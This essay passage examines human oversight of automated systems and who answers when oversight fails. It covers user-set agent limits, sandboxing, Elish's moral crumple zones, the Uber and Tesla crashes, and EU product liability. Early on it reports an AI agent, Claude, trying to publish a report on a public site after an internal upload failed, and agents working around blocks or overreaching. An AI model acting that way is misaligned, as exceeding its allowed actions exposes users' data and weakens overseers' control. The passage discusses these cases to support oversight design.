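Limits are hard to set in advance. Each participant in another group of Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. They had reason to avoid "never", which in three of the four categories would also have blocked actions the task required. Useful limits need finer distinctions, such as "never delete anything older than a week". Most users will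 need a developer or administrator who knows the system to draft such limits.

Software also has to enforce the limits. Bun's tests threatened to overload the machine, so Sumner had the operating system cap their use of memory and processors, writing that they "needed stronger isolation than 'please'". The machine still crashed several times. Agents may also try to get around whatever blocks them. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do. This is a simple safe stop because the report stayed unpublished until somebody decided.

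Sampling is good at catching faults that recur across many files, but it misses most isolated ones. If 5% of Bun's 1,448 translated files had shared a mistake, a random sample of 60 would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time. If the 19 known regressions were in 19 different files, the same size sample would on average have contained fewer than one. Sumner could accept that because his team could repair a fault after users reported it. A hospital can't undo a fatal dose, so it needs limits or a stop as well as sampling.

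Appeals are cheap for the institution because few people make them, which is also their main weakness. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The person who hears an appeal must be as competent as a good initial decision-maker and must see the original application, not just the tool's summary. The applicant needs a notice that software made the decision and an explanation plain enough to reveal a mistake.

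Green's proposal comes before all of these. A public agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work, instead of assuming that a reviewer will make the algorithm safe. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. For a benefits agency, this would mean testing caseworkers alone, the system alone and the two together on past cases before using the system on real families. Few agencies employ people who can run such a trial, and those who vote on the result would need to understand why 90% agreement between caseworkers and the system is little evidence that the oversight works.

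The proposal has drawbacks. A trial takes months, and a developer may replace the model before it ends, so approval would have to lapse after major changes. The proposal also puts the whole burden of proof on the new system. Caseworkers who wrongly refuse one family in ten never had to pass such a trial, and their errors continue during every month of delay. Measuring the existing process to the same standard would answer most of this objection, because the agency would then have to defend whichever option it chose, including changing nothing.

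## Who answers when an intervention fails

Any arrangement of people and software will sometimes fail, and somebody will have to explain the harm, put it right or pay for it. Documenting an intervention point helps to establish who that should be, because the documentation records what each person was supposed to do and what they did.

Suppose the hiring tool misreads a foreign nursing certificate and the nurse gets a rejection. The tool's specification required it to hold the rejection until the recruiter had checked the original certificate. The record can show where this process failed.

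| What the record shows | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|
| The tool didn't flag the certificate, though the developer knew it misread such documents | Developer |
| The tool flagged it, but the recruiter had 300 flagged applications that month instead of 90 | Manager who set the workload |
| The recruiter had the time and the document, and confirmed the rejection without opening it | Recruiter |
| The recruiter overruled the tool, but the software sent the rejection anyway | Developer, or whoever configured the software |

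If the specification said only that "the recruiter checks rejections", the recruiter would probably get the blame in all four cases. Documentation can therefore shift blame to the person with the least control as easily as it can show who failed.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation, and it can happen without anyone planning it.

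One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But no instrument showed them the water level directly, and the tank they had to infer it from stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and cut corners on valve tests. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

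In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the automation disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose until the wings lost lift, when he needed to lower it. Neither pilot could feel through the control stick what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. The plane hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other planes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

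Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the failure is treated as the pilot's. A developer's specification could have the same effect if it set a reaction time that nobody had tested.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses because its software indicated to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. People blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault unless patients reported pain, and that the press covered the accidents only after months of inquiries. These cases were chosen to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take undue blame, but they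 suggest that undue blame is most likely in the first days after an accident, when the operator's mistake is visible but the design faults are still hidden.

### When it is fair to blame an operator

Blaming an operator for a failed intervention is fair only if the operator had four things:

- knowledge: they could tell that something was wrong and what to do about it;
- means: they had a control that worked;
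- time: they had long enough to notice, decide and act;
- authority: they could use the control without being punished for it.

These conditions overlap with those Sterz and colleagues propose for effective oversight, but they leave out the intention to reduce the risk, because we may fairly blame someone who could have acted and didn't care to.

The Therac-25 technicians lacked knowledge, and to a large extent so did the Three Mile Island operators. The Air France pilots had working controls, full authority and, in theory, enough time, so they seem to deserve some blame. But confusing alarms and poor training made their mistake much more likely.

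The time condition needs care. A driver who looks up from a phone half a second before a crash has no time left to act, but had plenty before looking down. An operator whose job demands unbroken attention for hours has enough time in theory but not in practice. Even where all four conditions hold, the operator's carelessness doesn't make a developer's carelessness any less serious.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

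On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites a report that the Volvo system would otherwise have been expected to stop the car in time. Within about a week, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

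The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its final report in November 2019. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the drop in attention from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash.

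Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which sold its self-driving division the following year. The driver was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

The driver deserves some blame. She knew her task and was free to brake, and she would have had more time to do so if she had been watching. But Uber had given her the kind of long, uneventful watch that Bainbridge had warned about decades earlier. Lapses in attention were predictable, and telling drivers to stay alert was an inadequate safeguard. Uber could have kept the second person in the car or left the Volvo's automatic braking on as a backup. It could also have used software to detect inattention through a driver-facing camera like the one that recorded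 her looking down, which could have warned her in time.

### The verdict against Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using it on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit, then dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

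According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. Its manual said that Autosteer, the steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", but the software let McGee use it on this road. In three months he had also collected 23 "strikeouts", each of which shut Autosteer off because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carried on. Tesla's data showed that its warnings weren't working for this driver.

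Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn people about the danger of not watching the road because that danger was obvious. The judge, Beth Bloom, replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which a jury might not find obvious. McGee had accepted that he was responsible for driving safely, but thought of the system as a copilot that would avoid crashes. A person can easily believe both. Drivers who are told that they are responsible at all times know whom others will blame, but they also need to know why they have to watch the road, for example because the car may not brake for a vehicle parked across the end of it.

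In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The split applied only to the compensation. For example, the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million for their pain and suffering. Tesla's 33% of that is about $19.5 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

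Tesla asked for a different judgment or a new trial. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending when it was last saved in August.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the main business case against the verdict. It argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that punishing a company for omitting further safety features will discourage it from adding any. It also warns that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for things that aren't there and be hit from behind.

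That argument is reasonable for braking but weaker for the road restriction. The plaintiffs had evidence that General Motors already limited its own system to suitable roads, and the NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other manufacturers in 2017. Causation is less certain, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. The 33% is therefore the jury's judgment of how much the design contributed, not a measurement.

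The result also depended on who was hurt. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most US states a driver who bore 67% of the fault would have collected no damages. In the first trial over such a death, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Courts may therefore put less pressure on developers to guard against inattention when the inattentive person is the victim.

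### Demands that no operator can meet

IEEE wants developers to set the requirements for operators in order to protect the public, but a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to ask for too much. It can easily write that the operator "must remain fully attentive and verify every output", though nobody can do this for a whole shift. If something goes wrong, the developer can defend itself by claiming that the operator misused the system by breaking the instructions.

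Tesla's manual comes close to this. Amazon came close too when it responded to the Rekognition test by citing a threshold that its own software didn't set by default. The AI Act could make the problem worse because Article 26 requires deploying organisations to follow the developer's instructions.

One answer is to make developers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. Florida law already includes a test of whether a product is as safe as consumers would expect when they use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from ordinary human behaviour. That surely includes a reviewer's attention drifting after 200 correct outputs. This approach works well when the developer has records like those of McGee's strikeouts, but it depends on somebody being able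 to sue or investigate. It is also slow. The Key Largo crash happened in 2019, and the appeal was still undecided seven years later. Florida courts also say that manufacturers don't have to make products foolproof, so a developer can't be sure in advance how much inattention it has to design for.

Rules can also limit what a developer may leave to the operator. The AI Act's article on risk management requires developers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then to control the risks that remain, and to provide information and, where appropriate, training. A developer that could easily stop its software from running in unsuitable conditions should not rely on a warning in the manual. In a more drastic version of this approach that Elish describes, Google decided it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in difficult situations,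 and changed the focus of its self-driving programme. Such rules seem the best answer to the objection because they apply before anyone is hurt, but "technically feasible" leaves room for argument, and the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

A published specification gives outsiders a chance to object. If a developer states that one recruiter can check 60 rejections an hour, recruiters, unions and researchers can test the figure. Publication alone is a weak safeguard, since a developer can ignore criticism or write something too vague to test. A stronger safeguard would add a rule that a developer may use misuse as a defense only if people with the stated training did what the specification requires in realistic trials. To use that defense, Tesla would have needed evidence that ordinary drivers stay attentive while Autopilot steers.

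The objection defeats a rule that requires only that operators be competent, but it is much weaker against a rule that also limits what developers can demand of operators. Even under the second rule, the remedies work better for a pedestrian's family than for a rejected job applicant, who will probably never learn that the recruiter had one minute to review each application.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

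The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against a developer. According to the law firm Covington (2025), it treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Proving a defect in an AI system is hard when the manufacturer holds all the evidence. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose it. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible, understandable form, which may mean organising it specially. After a failed intervention, the disclosed evidence could include test results for the review screen or logs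 showing that operators routinely ignored an alert.

Courts must presume a defect in some situations, such as when the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they allege is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the difficulty test, which may conflict with the directive.

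An operator's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes to a third party. If a case like Benavides arose under these rules, the bystanders could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover a share from the driver. This only partly removes the manufacturer's incentive to blame the operator, because it can still argue that the operator's conduct was the whole cause and that its product wasn't defective, and it may owe less to an injured operator who was at fault.

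The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination or a lost job opportunity by themselves, so a nurse whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected would normally have to rely on other law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make other claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in February 2025.

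Member states must have national law in place by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. In August, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Where a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, so the older national rules will still matter there.

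### Contracts and professional duties

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, contracts are often the main way to find out whether a promised human check is real. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a provider that promises to pay the client if a human fallback fails. If a failure costs the client *v* and the client can prove it with probability *θ*, the payment *L* has to satisfy

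*L* ≥ *v* / *θ*

to cover the client's losses on average. For a loss of €10,000 that the client can prove half the time, the provider must promise €20,000. If the client looks for mistakes with the same AI model that made them, it will miss more of them. If *θ* falls to 40%, the payment rises to €25,000.

Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss. English courts enforce such a clause unless the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted keeping human reviewers capable as such an interest. The client also can't collect more than the provider's money and insurance will cover. Bauer runs a compliance firm, and the model's numbers are not estimates from real contracts, but the problem of proof is real. A simpler contract would require the provider to regularly report results from seeded-error tests and let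 the client leave if the results fall short.

Contracts can also shift costs unfairly. A software company might require an employer to reimburse it for every claim, including those that its own faults cause. Such a clause can settle which company pays, but it can't remove an injured person's rights under the directive. Reed Smith advises companies to state clearly in their contracts who is responsible for safety updates and who must supply the information needed to defend a claim. An employer should also insist on a list of known faults and a tested workload limit, because without them it may pay for mistakes its recruiter could not have caught.

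Some operators have professional duties that no contract with a developer can remove. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers met all four conditions for fair blame: they knew how to look up a case, had the means and time to do so, and had full authority over what they filed.

Professional duties are less fair when an employer controls the conditions of work. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish argues that this responsibility has stayed the same while automation has taken over much of the control. A doctor who signs insurance denials has a similar problem if the company sets the pace. The duty can help the doctor by giving them a reason to refuse to sign unread files, since signing would breach professional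 standards, but only if they can refuse without losing their job. Recruiters generally have no licence or professional regulator to invoke, so their protection has to come from the specification, their employment contract and the law.
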